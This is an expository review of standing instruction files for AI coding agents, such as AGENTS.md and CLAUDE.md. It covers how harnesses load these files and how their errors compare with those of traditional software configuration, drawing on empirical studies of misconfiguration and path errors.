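# Standing instructions to AI agents as a source of misconfiguration

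## What standing instruction files are and what it means to misconfigure an agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It opens files, runs commands and chooses its next step based on the results. The harness, the software around the model, loads the model's instructions, runs its tools and returns the results to it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programming. The model retains nothing between sessions, so developers write what it should always know in a text file, called an instruction file, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The file is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md (.md stands for Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists) and is written in ordinary language that a new colleague could also follow.

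Software has had configuration files for decades. These files sit outside the program and control settings such as which database it connects to or how much memory it can use. Engineers have long studied how they go wrong, and some of the findings may also apply to agents' instruction files, which do a similar job. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from coding agents, because their instruction files are in public repositories (project folders with a full history of changes) where researchers can collect them. Agents that answer customers or handle office paperwork also run on standing instructions, but their operators seldom publish them.

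Here is a short invented example, for a service that takes the orders of a web shop:

```
# Orders service
- Build with `make build`. Run the tests with `make test`.
- `src/api/` holds the code that handles web requests.
- `src/db/` holds the code that reads and writes the database.
- `migrations/` holds the scripts that change the database layout.
- Use 4-space indentation.
- Run the tests before every commit.
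- Never edit a script in `migrations/` once it is on the main branch.
```

The three lines about folders describe the project, and anyone can check them by looking at it. The last three lines are rules for what the agent should do. Inspecting the project may show that nobody follows a rule, but it can't prove the rule false. The line about building is partly a rule and partly a description, because it is an instruction to use a certain command and holds only as long as the project defines that command. The file omits the reason for the prohibition at the end, as such files often do. The live database has already run those scripts, so editing one would give new copies of the database a different layout from the live one.

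### How the text reaches the model

A model acts on its context: all the text before it at that moment, including instructions, conversation and the results of tools. An instruction file has an effect only if the harness finds it and puts it there. Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, went through the documentation of five coding agents and listed the files that each one looks for. One entry has changed since. Claude Code used to ignore AGENTS.md, and Anthropic added support for it in version 2.1.277. With that correction the list looks like this:

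| Tool | Instruction files in a project |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | `CLAUDE.md`; by default `AGENTS.md` only if there is no project `CLAUDE.md` |
| Codex | `AGENTS.md`, `AGENTS.override.md` |
| GitHub Copilot | `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, `.github/instructions/*.md`; also `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md` |
| Cursor | `AGENTS.md`; `.cursorrules` (deprecated) |
| Gemini | `GEMINI.md` |

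Suppose a developer starts Claude Code in the folder `shop/orders/`. The harness gathers instruction files from four scopes, which Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists from broadest to narrowest: a file that the company's IT department installs on every machine, the developer's personal file in the home directory, the project's shared file, and a private `CLAUDE.local.md` for one person's notes on one project. It looks for project files in the working folder and every folder above it, and places the text of `shop/CLAUDE.md` before that of `shop/orders/CLAUDE.md`. It then joins all the files end to end, so the model receives both earlier and later files, and the later ones do not replace the earlier ones.

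Where a line contains an @ sign and a path, the harness inserts the contents of that file before passing the text to the model, and it follows such imports up to four steps deep. It also removes HTML comments, so maintainers can leave notes for one another that the model does not receive at launch. If a subfolder such as `shop/orders/src/db/` has its own CLAUDE.md, the harness adds it only after the agent reads or changes another file in that folder.

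The assembled text goes to the model as a user message, after the system prompt (the opening text that the tool's maker supplies). The running example therefore arrives in the same form as something a person typed. Anthropic describes such text as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. For anything that must happen without fail, Anthropic recommends hooks, which are commands the harness runs at fixed moments whatever the model decides.

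According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex searches for AGENTS.md from the working folder upwards and stops at the project root, by default the folder that contains the version-control data. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex then assembles the opening prompt. Each piece of text has a role, and the roles are ranked from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant. (Vendors train their models to respect such a ranking, called the instruction hierarchy.) Codex supplies OpenAI's base instructions, then a developer message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. The contents of the instruction files follow in a message with the user role, with the more specific ones later. A note on the current folder comes next, and the developer's request comes last. The request also has the user role, so in both products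 the standing file and the task have the same nominal rank.

Codex also shows how joining texts differs from combining settings. Its conventional settings file, `config.toml`, consists of named keys with values, and a project can contain several such files. OpenAI states that when two of them set the same key, the file closest to the working folder takes precedence. AGENTS.md files have no keys to compare. The harness can put one after the other, but the model has to determine whether two statements concern the same thing and, if so, which one prevails.

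Tools differ in the order in which they load instruction files and in how much they read. In Claude Code a personal file comes before the project's file. Snowflake's *Instruction files*, the documentation for the data company's agent, gives the opposite order, with the workspace first and the user's files after it. It also gives a limit of roughly 100,000 characters in total, beyond which the tool skips whole files. Codex has an adjustable limit on how much it reads from each AGENTS.md. At launch, Claude Code loads a file in full unless it exceeds 4 MiB, in which case it loads none of it. A subfolder file loaded later has a much lower limit, which is 40,000 characters on a model with a context of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If the file is longer than that, the model gets only the start, with a note to open the rest. The eight-line example fits within any of these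 limits, but a long file that several tools share may reach one model whole and another cut short.

Instruction files can also load more than once. When a conversation outgrows the context, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Claude Code then rereads the project's main file from disk, but it doesn't reload subfolder files until the agent next works in those folders. Compaction can remove an instruction that someone gave only in conversation.

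### How common the files are, and what they contain

Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) report the largest count that includes the files' full contents in *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*. In March 2026 they scanned 36,710 public repositories that a classifier had judged to be real engineering projects, and found configuration for a coding agent in 4,738, or about 13 percent. Of those, 4,463 had instruction files (9,470 files in all), and most used no other kind of configuration. Hooks, which unlike instruction files do enforce something, appeared in 101 repositories, and other kinds of configuration were also much rarer than instruction files.

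The sample included only established projects that were at least 18 months old and had at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users), two contributors and 352 recorded changes. It left out company code and the many new projects that people have built with agents from the first day. Nine months is also a long time in this field. The 13 percent figure is therefore best taken as a minimum for today.

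The earlier study by Galster and colleagues gives a breakdown by format from February 2026. Of 4,768 instruction files, 34.4 percent were CLAUDE.md, 31.6 percent were AGENTS.md and 29.2 percent were in Copilot's own format, with GEMINI.md and .cursorrules far behind. These shares somewhat understate the use of AGENTS.md, because about 300 of the CLAUDE.md files contained little more than a pointer to it. The pointers were a sensible workaround while Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md directly. It now does, so the shares may well have changed.

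*On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025) sorted 253 CLAUDE.md files by topic. Two inspectors labelled each file independently, and a third helped settle their disagreements, which affected 113 of 1,228 labels. Commands for building and running the program appeared in 77.1 percent of files, implementation details such as code style in 71.9 percent, architecture in 64.8 percent, testing in 60.5 percent and security in 8.7 percent. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, widened the study to 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories and three tools. Testing appeared in 75.9 percent of these files, implementation details in 70.8 percent, architecture in 68.1 percent, security in 14.8 percent and performance in 14.5 percent. The invented file above covers fairly typical subjects but is short. The median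 real file had 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and about 335 for Codex. Lengths varied widely, from 21 lines for one Python library to 329 lines in 74 sections for another project.

These categories sort content by topic, so they don't show how many lines are rules and how many are descriptions. A heading like "architecture" suggests descriptions, while "development process", which Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found in 37.2 percent of the CLAUDE.md files, suggests rules. Implementation details could be either. The proportion matters because only descriptions can be checked against the project to see whether they are true.

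### Other standing instructions

Instruction files are the best-documented part of a larger body of text that also includes system prompts, which come before them. OpenAI publishes the base instructions for Codex with its code, and users can replace them. Companies that build their own agents also write system prompts, but the datasets above contain none of these.

Skill files are instructions for a particular job, such as preparing a release, that the harness loads only when the user calls for them or the model selects them as relevant. Galster and colleagues counted 2,430 skills, about one for every four instruction files. Skills can include programs and reference documents, but 85.5 percent of the 601 in their earlier study had neither, so most skills are also prose.

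Memory files are notes that the agent writes for itself. Claude Code keeps an index of them and loads the index's first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is less, into every conversation. It stores the notes on the developer's machine, outside the repository, so a survey of public code cannot find them. Helper agents in Claude Code can also have a memory, but Galster and colleagues found no repository that contained one. Memory files are standing instructions that a person may never have written or read, and there is almost no public data on their errors.

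### What counts as a misconfiguration

A misconfiguration is a setting or instruction that makes a working system behave in a way its operator did not intend. The second line of the example would be a misconfiguration if `make test` ran only the project's quick tests and the full set needed `make test-all`. The harness would load the file, the model would follow it, the quick tests would pass, and the agent could commit code that breaks the shop's payments. Every component would work as intended, and editing that one line would fix the fault.

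A bug, by contrast, is a fault in the program. Bolin reports that when Codex first supported external tools, a bug caused it to list them in an inconsistent order, which prevented the system from reusing earlier computation. Instructions in AGENTS.md could not have caused or fixed this bug.

In a borderline case, the file is correct and clear and the harness loads it, but the model doesn't follow it. Strictly, this isn't misconfiguration, but it looks the same to the operator as a file that never loaded. Anthropic tells users with this problem to check which files are in the context, make the wording more specific, and look for contradictions. Anyone who studies misconfigured agents also has to consider cases where the model fails to follow correct instructions, if only to distinguish them from misconfiguration.

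A bad prompt does harm only once. For example, a developer who types "skip the tests this time" gets one untested change. If the same words are in the shared instruction file, they apply in every session, for every colleague who downloads the project. Prompts can also become configuration. Anthropic advises developers to add a line to CLAUDE.md when they type the same correction as in the previous session, which makes the correction permanent even if it suited only those two sessions.

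Tampering differs from misconfiguration in intent. An attacker could plant the same line that a careless colleague might write, and the agent would behave the same way. But the defences differ. Claude Code asks for approval before a project's file imports text from outside the working folder, and Codex ignores a project's settings folder until the user marks the project as trusted. Neither precaution helps against an honest mistake by someone on the team.

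The definition depends on the word "operator", which in a team can refer to several people. The author of a line, the colleague who runs the session and the company that installed a file on both their machines may all want different things. For example, Claude Code by default counts a private CLAUDE.local.md as a CLAUDE.md, so when a developer adds one to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, the tool stops loading the team's file for that developer. The private notes work as intended, but the developer's sessions no longer include the team's rules, such as the one about `migrations/`.

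### How far the comparison with ordinary configuration goes

An instruction file is configuration in several respects. It persists, so an error repeats until someone removes it. It is shared, so the error reaches people who did not write it and may not know it is there. Developers edit the file separately from the code it describes, so someone can rename `src/db/` and pass every test without opening AGENTS.md. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also found that these files, like configuration code, change through frequent small additions.

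Instruction files are less like ordinary configuration in form. Ordinary configuration usually has a schema, which lists the permitted keys and the kind of value each may take. If a project's `config.toml` contains a key that Codex reserves for the user's own settings, Codex ignores it and prints a warning at startup. A misspelt `make biuld` in AGENTS.md produces no warning, since any sequence of words is a valid instruction file. Configuration researchers would call practically every mistake in such a file legal but wrong, because it passes every format check but still produces the wrong behaviour. How much do established methods of checking configuration depend on a schema, and could comparing an instruction file with the project itself catch some of the same mistakes?

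A language model is also a less consistent interpreter than a database server, which does the same thing each time it reads the same setting. The model samples its output, so two runs on the same file can differ, and the vendor may replace the model while the file stays the same. Anthropic evidently expects such replacements to cause trouble, because the audit command in Claude Code checks for, among other things, "instructions written for older models". An instruction may seldom be simply right or wrong, and the useful measure may be adherence, the share of cases in which an agent does what an applicable instruction requires. If so, someone who changes one line needs to know how many runs it takes to tell whether the change helped.

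The remaining difference could favour the agent. If somebody has renamed the folder `src/db/` to `src/storage/`, a conventional program given the old path will typically stop with an error. An agent can list the folders, find the likely successor and carry on, losing only a few seconds. But it can also create a new `src/db/` and put new code there. Even if the agent finds the right folder, unless it corrects or reports the outdated line, the line stays in the file for the next session, which may use a model that handles it worse. Only controlled runs of real agents can show which of these outcomes is usual, and for which kinds of line.

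## How often software is misconfigured, and why

Researchers have collected failures in ordinary software configuration for well over a decade and traced many of them to a cause, which gives a baseline for judging instruction files. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) was one of the first systematic attempts, and examined 546 cases in which a wrong configuration had caused a problem. Of these, 309 came from a commercial storage system with thousands of customers, and 237 came from four open-source programs, CentOS (a version of the Linux operating system), MySQL (a database), Apache (a web server) and OpenLDAP (a directory of an organisation's users). The researchers sampled at random from cases resolved in the previous two years, checked one another's classifications and asked developers for help.

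Between 70.0 and 85.5 percent of the cases, depending on the system, were mistakes in a parameter, which is a named setting that takes a value. The rest involved incompatible versions or wrongly configured components. About half of the parameter mistakes were legal but wrong. For example, MySQL accepts `AutoCommit = True`, but the setting can slow the database down. The other parameter mistakes broke a rule of the software, as when an administrator of the storage system wrote `iqn_DEV_domain` in a setting that accepts only lower-case letters.

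Yin and colleagues also counted a value as illegal if it was acceptable alone but did not fit with another setting. In one of their examples, PHP, a language for building websites, could open 400 lasting connections to a MySQL database that accepted only 300. Such inconsistencies made up 12.2 to 29.7 percent of parameter mistakes. When Yin and colleagues presented the study, they broke the results down by system:

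| System | Cases | Parameter mistakes | Of those, legal but wrong | Arose at first use | Message pinpointed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage system | 309 | 79.6% | 46.3% | 53.4% | 15.5% |
| CentOS | 60 | 70.0% | 61.9% | 66.6% | 11.7% |
| MySQL | 55 | 85.5% | 51.1% | 81.6% | 7.2% |
| Apache | 60 | 83.4% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 13.3% |
| OpenLDAP | 62 | 79.0% | 46.9% | 91.9% | 14.5% |

With about 60 cases for each open-source program, chance could move one of these shares by ten points or more, so small differences between the rows mean little. But in every system, most errors arose during initial setup, and at most one case in six produced a message that pointed to the mistake. Even when a value plainly broke a rule, the software pinpointed it in only 4.3 to 26.9 percent of cases. Between 9.7 and 27.3 percent of all errors made the system completely unavailable.

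Systems that had previously worked accounted for 32.4 percent of the storage cases and 16.7 percent of the CentOS cases. Yin and colleagues concluded that complex systems are more likely to develop configuration errors partway through their use. The difference may also reflect who reports problems. A storage customer with a support contract can call about a fault years after installation, while many people who ask strangers for help with MySQL may still be trying to get it running.

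### What share of failures comes from configuration

All 546 cases were misconfigurations, so they can't show how common misconfiguration is. That takes a sample of failures of every kind, such as support tickets. *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2015) cites work by Yin's team at a storage company, where configuration accounted for 27 percent of all support cases and 31 percent of the most severe ones. Yin and colleagues also showed a breakdown with configuration at 31 percent and software bugs at 15 percent. Zhou (2011), a member of the same team, analysed several thousand tickets at a vendor of business systems and attributed 25 percent to misconfiguration and 5 percent to bugs. Configuration was therefore either about twice or five times as common a cause as bugs, depending on which tickets the researchers counted. *Understanding Customer Problem Troubleshooting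 from Storage System Logs* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2009) found that hardware failures and misconfigurations dominated 636,108 cases from 100,000 storage systems.

The result also depends on what counts as a configuration problem. Xu, Pandey and Klemmer (2016) report in *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* that more than half of the 1,000 customer cases their group sampled for a study of configuration errors were only questions about how to set something up. If the 27 percent includes such questions at the same rate, actual errors caused fewer than 14 percent of the company's tickets.

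Public outage reports cover provider failures that reached many customers, whereas a ticket usually concerns one customer's system. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) covers a year of such reports, from 2020, by Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. Configuration errors were the leading stated cause, followed by overload and network faults. Their lead was widest among outages that hit several regions at once, perhaps because a configuration change can spread everywhere within minutes, while a broken machine affects one building. But the operators gave no cause for 122 (45.69 percent) of the events. Amazon gave a cause for only 2.1 percent of its events, too few to include.

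What operators publish still limits what researchers can learn. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected public incident reports to test how well language models find the causes of incidents. They considered nine cloud services but dropped three because most of those services' reports had too little information about causes and remedies, and a fourth, Amazon, because it had published only 17 reports. They kept only the reports from the other five services that included both a cause and a remedy. Any percentage from such a collection describes the incidents that operators chose to explain, which may differ from the rest.

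*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's own database of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Bugs in code caused 21.5 percent of the severe incidents studied in depth, but only 7.6 percent of the remedies were code changes. Engineers under pressure prefer whatever ends the outage fastest, such as rolling back to an earlier version, so the type of remedy doesn't show how many incidents began with a configuration error.

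In *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) searched 168,054 forum questions about widely used programs, such as MySQL and the web servers Apache and Nginx, for phrases such as "config error". They read the 2,313 matches by hand and kept 823 that a configuration change had solved. That is 0.5 percent of the questions, against 27 percent of the storage company's tickets. Much of the gap probably comes from the search, because someone whose website has become slow, and who doesn't suspect a setting, won't write "config error" in the question.

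Configuration ranks high in the ticket and outage samples, but they don't give a single rate of misconfiguration. They also don't show how likely a particular configuration is to be wrong, because nobody counted the configurations that caused no trouble. By contrast, Galster and colleagues could count thousands of instruction files in public repositories, but the failures these files cause mostly happen in private sessions that researchers can't see.

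### Settings that almost nobody changes

Xu, Jin and colleagues asked whether software has more settings than its users need. Their main data were the settings of every customer who ran one version of a commercial storage system, many thousands in all. They used 168 Apache and 260 MySQL configurations from forums and mailing lists only to check the findings from the storage system.

For 223 of the storage system's 412 parameters, fewer than 1 percent of customers had changed the default value, and nobody had changed 96 of them. Only 25 parameters, or 6.1 percent, had been changed by more than half of the customers. The corresponding shares were 10.0 percent for MySQL and 16.7 percent for Apache. Xu and colleagues estimated that the storage company could hide or remove 51.9 percent of the parameters and affect fewer than 1 percent of its customers.

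Settings accumulate because adding one is easier than removing one. Each release of the storage system added 13.65 parameters on average and removed 1.87. MapReduce, the part of Hadoop that spreads computations over many machines, went from 17 parameters in April 2006 to 173 in October 2013. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers hesitate to remove a parameter because they might break existing installations, or because someone else introduced it and they don't know enough about it. They quote a discussion in which Hadoop's developers were unsure of the best value for an internal timing rule, and one proposed "how about making it configurable?" A search of the mailing lists and the web turned up no one who had ever used the resulting setting.

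To estimate the harm, the team reviewed 620 configuration problems that users had reported. In 17.3 percent of the storage cases and 48.5 percent of the Apache cases, users had made no error but couldn't find or set the right parameter. Where users had made an error, it was often leaving a default unchanged, as in 94 of 207 storage cases (45.4 percent) and 24 of 45 MySQL cases (53.3 percent). One Hadoop user kept the default location for stored data, a folder for temporary files, and lost data on a dozen machines when they restarted.

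These findings show that unused settings are common, but they give only indirect evidence that unused settings cause errors. In the storage system, only 3.2 percent of the wrongly kept defaults involved a parameter that fewer than 5 percent of customers set, so removing the obscure half of the parameters would have directly prevented few of these errors. Xu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the clutter keeps users from studying the settings that matter, but they acknowledge that their data cannot show whether fewer settings lead to fewer errors. Surplus lines in an instruction file could do more harm than surplus parameters, because the harness puts every line into the model's context, whereas a program can run on a default that nobody looks at.

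### Whether older classifications still fit

Liu and colleagues found Yin's categories of little help in explaining why errors happen. They give the example of a system that ran out of memory on a large dataset because its memory limit was very low. In their view, Yin's scheme would place this case vaguely among component errors. It would fit at least as well among the legal-but-wrong parameters, so the example is not the best one. But it is true that the older categories mainly record where a mistake is, and someone who wants to prevent the next one also needs to know why it happened. Liu and colleagues sorted their 823 cases by root cause instead:

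| Root cause | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setting breaks a rule of the software | 111 | 13.5% | `query_cache_size-128M`, with a minus sign in place of the equals sign |
| A resource is missing, busy or off limits | 240 | 29.2% | Apache uses a network port that another setting has already taken |
| Components do not fit together | 119 | 14.5% | The PHP module's version does not match Apache 2.4 |
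| The user misunderstands what the setting does | 353 | 42.9% | A developer wants to keep media files private, but an active option lets anyone open them |

In 165 cases, a fifth of the total, the configuration pointed to something that did not exist, such as a file in a different folder or a port where no program was listening. A checker could find many of these without knowing the user's plans. The 353 misunderstandings are harder to detect, because the setting is valid and only the user knows that the result is not what they wanted. In 317 of them, the software gave no error message.

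Only 13.5 percent of Liu and colleagues' cases broke a rule of the software, compared with about half of the parameter mistakes in Yin's study. This difference doesn't mean that users have become better at following rules, because Liu and colleagues counted mismatched components and missing resources separately and measured shares of all errors, not only of parameter mistakes. Their cases also aren't all new. The data include questions that people were still consulting more than ten years after they were asked, and both studies cover MySQL and Apache.

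It is still unclear whether the methods for diagnosing misconfiguration suit current cases. Liu and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on detecting and diagnosing misconfigurations and found that almost all of those from before 2012 dealt with crashes and similarly obvious failures. Work on slow or insecure systems became common only later. They could obtain only six of the tools, four of which worked only with the programs their inventors had tested. They concluded that there were too few tools and public test cases for a fair comparison.

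### Why people get settings wrong

Configuration is difficult because settings interact, as well as because there are so many of them. Liu and colleagues describe a user who set MySQL's `read_buffer_size` higher than `max_allowed_packet`, after which the database broke down while importing data. In another case, one value had to be at least as large as the sum of three others. Manuals often omit such constraints, so even a careful reader can break one unknowingly. The order of lines can matter too. Yin and colleagues mention an installation in which one PHP extension had to come before another. Instruction files also have hidden constraints, such as the clash between a private `CLAUDE.local.md` and a team's AGENTS.md.

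A setting can also fail because of its surroundings. Between 21.7 and 57.3 percent of the errors in Yin's study involved configuration outside the system under examination, sometimes on a different machine. Upgrades often trigger such failures. Of the 56 cases in which Liu and colleagues found incompatible components, 32 followed an upgrade, and one user had trouble with an option that the database PostgreSQL had dropped after version 9.5. A setting can also fail when nobody changes anything. Chen and colleagues reproduce an alert from a Microsoft service, and one of the failures listed was a configuration issue that blocked authentication because an application's secret keys had expired. Instruction files can fail because of their surroundings too.

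Users can learn from a mistake only if they notice it and can find the cause. Liu and colleagues judged the software's feedback insufficient in 338 of their 823 cases. For example, a user whose web server needed a newer encryption library saw only "The connection was reset". In Yin's study, clear messages made diagnosis considerably faster, but a misleading message could be worse than no message at all.

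Finally, some interfaces make mistakes easy. Xu, Pandey and Klemmer attribute about 30 percent of the Apache problems they studied on one forum to inconsistency and ambiguity. People guess how an unfamiliar setting works from a familiar one, and often guess wrong. For example, a password in a MySQL configuration needs quotation marks, but PHP's setting for error reports does not. If a user sets certain options twice, Hadoop stops with an error, while Nginx keeps one of the two values without warning. One user wrote underscores instead of hyphens in `X-FORWARDED-PROTO`, which caused a program to switch from an encrypted to an unencrypted connection.

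Xu, Pandey and Klemmer see a more general problem in the plain text files that most server software uses for configuration. People can change anything in these files, but most of the explanation is in a separate manual, which for MySQL 5.5 was 4,502 pages long. An instruction file has no quotation marks or option names to get wrong, so it largely avoids those errors. But it is also a plain text file, and an empty one gives its author no hint of what the agent needs to know, which other files the harness will load, or how the model will interpret a sentence.

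### Whether users or designers are to blame

Developers have often regarded misconfiguration as the user's fault. When researchers reported that a server reacted badly to a wrong setting, one of its developers replied that people who don't work exactly and carefully "should not maintain the server at all". The manual of Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, had this warning about eight numeric settings: "Don't even think about adjusting these unless you understand the algorithms". Yin and colleagues complained that developers don't think carefully when they design configuration, and that they move on once a problem turns out to be a configuration error.

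Some evidence supports the developers' view. Liu and colleagues put 36 of 52 syntax errors down to carelessness, such as misspellings and missing brackets. People answering the forum questions often advised the user to read the documentation, and Xu, Pandey and Klemmer describe three cases where the manual contained the solution. But those 36 slips are only 4 percent of the 823 cases. By far the largest group of users misunderstood what a valid setting does, and careful typing would not have helped them.

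Xu, Pandey and Klemmer blame the interfaces, which they argue still assume expert administrators when many administrators now have little training. Their evidence on this point is thin, since they planned a survey of administrators but report no results. They do show that people with a high reputation on a forum for administrators usually had a low one on its sister forum for programmers. Administrators and programmers are evidently different groups, and a programmer may badly misjudge what an administrator knows. The storage data from Xu, Jin and colleagues are better evidence against blaming users. The customers were mostly professional administrators, yet nearly half of their errors were defaults they should have changed.

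In his dissertation, *Hardening Cloud and Datacenter Systems against Misconfigurations*, Xu concludes that configuration is a user interface. Designers should expect wrong settings, detect them early and keep the configuration simple. Starting with design is better than starting with advice to be careful, because one improved default or message helps every installation, while advice helps only the users who follow it. But designers can't prevent every misconfiguration, because they don't know what a particular user wants. In more than two-fifths of Liu's cases, the problem was that the software did something valid that the user hadn't intended.

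For instruction files, the designer's responsibilities are harder to separate from the user's. The developer who writes the file decides what it contains and how to organise it, and so takes on some of the designer's work. The vendor still decides how to train the model, which files the harness loads and what warnings the harness prints. Telling the developer to read the manual is also less reasonable, because no manual specifies exactly how a model will weigh one sentence against another.

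### Five predictions for instruction files

If instruction files fail in the same ways as ordinary configuration, the predictions below should hold. Their thresholds rest partly on judgement, because the older studies counted reported failures, while most studies of instruction files count files or agent runs.

1. Where researchers can date a fault in an instruction file, more than half of the faults will have been there since someone first wrote the line. In Yin's study 53.4 to 91.9 percent of errors arose at first use. The prediction fails if most faults turn out to come from later changes to the project, which is quite possible, since code changes faster than a typical server's surroundings.

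2. At least one instruction file in ten will name a file, folder or command that the project does not have. Pointers to missing resources made up a fifth of the cases that Liu and colleagues collected. A careful count that finds fewer than one file in ten would refute this.

3. At least a fifth of the conflicts between instructions will involve text outside the file itself, such as another instruction file or the system prompt. This corresponds to the lower end of the range that Yin and colleagues found for errors that reached beyond the system under examination. If nearly all conflicts are between two lines of the same file, the comparison with ordinary configuration is misleading on this point.

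4. An agent that receives a wrong instruction will tell the user about it in fewer than one run in six. The servers in Yin's study pinpointed the error in 7.2 to 15.5 percent of cases. Of the five predictions this is perhaps the most likely to fail, because an agent can compare an instruction with the project and report a problem in its own words, which a database server can't do.

5. Deleting half of the lines in a long instruction file, starting with those that seem least relevant to the work, will not measurably reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. The storage company could have hidden or removed half of its parameters with almost no effect on customers. A clear drop in controlled runs would refute the prediction, and a clear improvement would mean that surplus instructions do more harm than surplus settings.

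## Instructions that are wrong on the day they are written

The first two predictions are that most faults are there from the start and that at least one file in ten names something missing. Testing them requires a list of the ways a new line can be wrong. The table below lists lines from the invented orders service, each with a fact about the project that would make it an error.

| Error | Line in the example | What would make it an error |
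|---|---|---|
| False description | `src/db/` holds the code that reads and writes the database | Half of the database queries are in `src/api/` |
| Rule the project already breaks | Use 4-space indentation | Most files in `src/db/` use two spaces |
| Pointer to nothing | Build with `make build` | The project defines no `build` command |
| Wording too vague to decide a case | Run the tests before every commit | A commit changes only a comment, and the tests take an hour |
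| Material that belongs elsewhere | Use 4-space indentation | A formatting program already sets the indentation |
| Missing instruction | Run the tests with `make test` | The tests need a running database, and no line mentions it |

A program can detect a reference to something that doesn't exist, and anyone who reads the code can spot a false description of it. A missing instruction is harder to notice, because the reader has to know what the agent needed.

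Reviewers' comments give some idea of how often each error occurs. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 2,870 pull requests (proposed changes) that touched instruction files in 2,246 popular repositories. They sorted human and AI reviewers' comments on those files into 16 concerns. The most common, with 775 comments, was that something was missing. Another 311 comments were about commands, paths or links that would not work, 262 about false statements, 201 about vague wording and 111 about material in the wrong place. In 46 cases, the text mentioned a file, command or practice that had never existed in the project. For example, one file described a `public` folder that the repository did not have, and the reviewer guessed that it came from the project's security advice to its users. These counts include only what reviewers noticed. Rules that the project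 already breaks have no category of their own, and a reviewer who looks only at the new text is unlikely to spot them.

Most new instructions get no such attention. Yang and colleagues included only pull requests with at least one review comment, but in 71.9 percent of them nobody made a substantive comment on the instruction file. About two-thirds of the pull requests added instructions without changing existing ones, so reviewers had no earlier wording to compare them with. In addition, 69 percent changed other files, usually code.

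Instructions that were drafted by an AI or adapted from another project or a template can also contain lines that were never true of the project they are used in. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 99 developers in which 71.7 percent said they had an AI draft their rules and then refined them, and 38.4 percent said they adapted rules from other projects or templates.

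Nearly half of a typical instruction file can be checked directly against the project for truth or existence. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, used language models to split the instruction files of about 6,000 popular repositories into 341,852 statements. In an average repository, 52.6 percent of the statements were rules, 29.8 percent were descriptions and 17.6 percent were references, such as commands and pointers to documents. In a small sample, a human reviewer agreed with the models about 82 percent of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description.

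### Paths that lead nowhere

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, ran such checks on 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. They started with the 36,710 projects that Galster and colleagues had collected, and left out files that were shorter than 20 lines or only pointed to another file. They checked path claims, which name a file or folder, and dependency rules, which restrict what one part of a program may use.

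A program extracted 41,090 path claims. It looked for text in code formatting that contained a slash and resembled a path, for example by ending in a common file extension. It also reconstructed full paths from folder diagrams. It skipped web addresses, placeholders such as `{name}`, and paths that the project excludes from version control. It then searched for each path in the project as it stood in early 2026. It also counted a path as found if it matched the end of a longer one, because some instruction files describe only one package of a large repository.

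The program could not find 2,182 of the paths, or 5.3 percent. To see how many were real errors, the first author reviewed a random sample of 180, with a language model proposing labels:

| What the missing path turned out to be | Cases |
|---|---|
| A real error | 76 |
| Not a path in the repository at all | 53 |
| A placeholder or example | 20 |
| A mistake by the extraction program | 18 |
| A file that the build generates or version control ignores | 13 |

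Of the program's warnings, 42 percent were real problems. Multiplying 5.3 percent by 0.42 gives an estimated error rate of 2.2 percent of all path claims, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.6. Ghimire and Damian had made the extraction generous so that it would miss few claims. They also reviewed 100 paths that the program had found, and 99 were correct.

The 2.2 percent error rate can be compared with the rate for the same projects' README files, which introduce a project to human readers. Only 521 READMEs contained any path claims, 1,857 in total. The program failed to find 12.2 percent of those paths, but only 29 percent of the sampled failures were real errors. Many of the others were paths in the user's own project. The estimated error rate for READMEs was 3.5 percent, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.6. Among projects where both kinds of file made path claims, the rates were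 about 2.1 percent for instruction files and 3.3 percent for READMEs, which Ghimire and Damian regard as similar. Developers describe a project's layout to agents far more often than to people, and apparently with no less care.

The 2.2 percent includes only references to things that don't exist. The line about `src/db/` passes this check if the folder exists, even if the line describes its contents wrongly, so the share of false descriptions remains unknown. Some errors also do more harm than others. In the experiments in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs but an outdated code location in none of 84.

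To date the errors, Ghimire and Damian went through the history of each instruction file and checked whether each missing path existed at the commit (recorded change) that added the claim. Of the missing paths, 1,737 had never existed while the claim was in the file, and 445 had existed and later disappeared. In the samples checked, only 31 percent of the paths that had never existed were real errors, compared with 30 of the 32 that had disappeared. Applying these rates to the full counts gives about 540 real errors that were there from the start and about 420 that came later. The share that was wrong from the start is therefore about 56 percent, compared with 80 percent in the unadjusted counts.

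For paths, the first prediction holds only narrowly. The 31 percent comes from 148 sampled paths, and by a rough calculation, sampling error alone could put the share of original errors between 50 and 62 percent. The study also followed files for a median of only 67 days, so a longer study would probably find more paths that had become stale.

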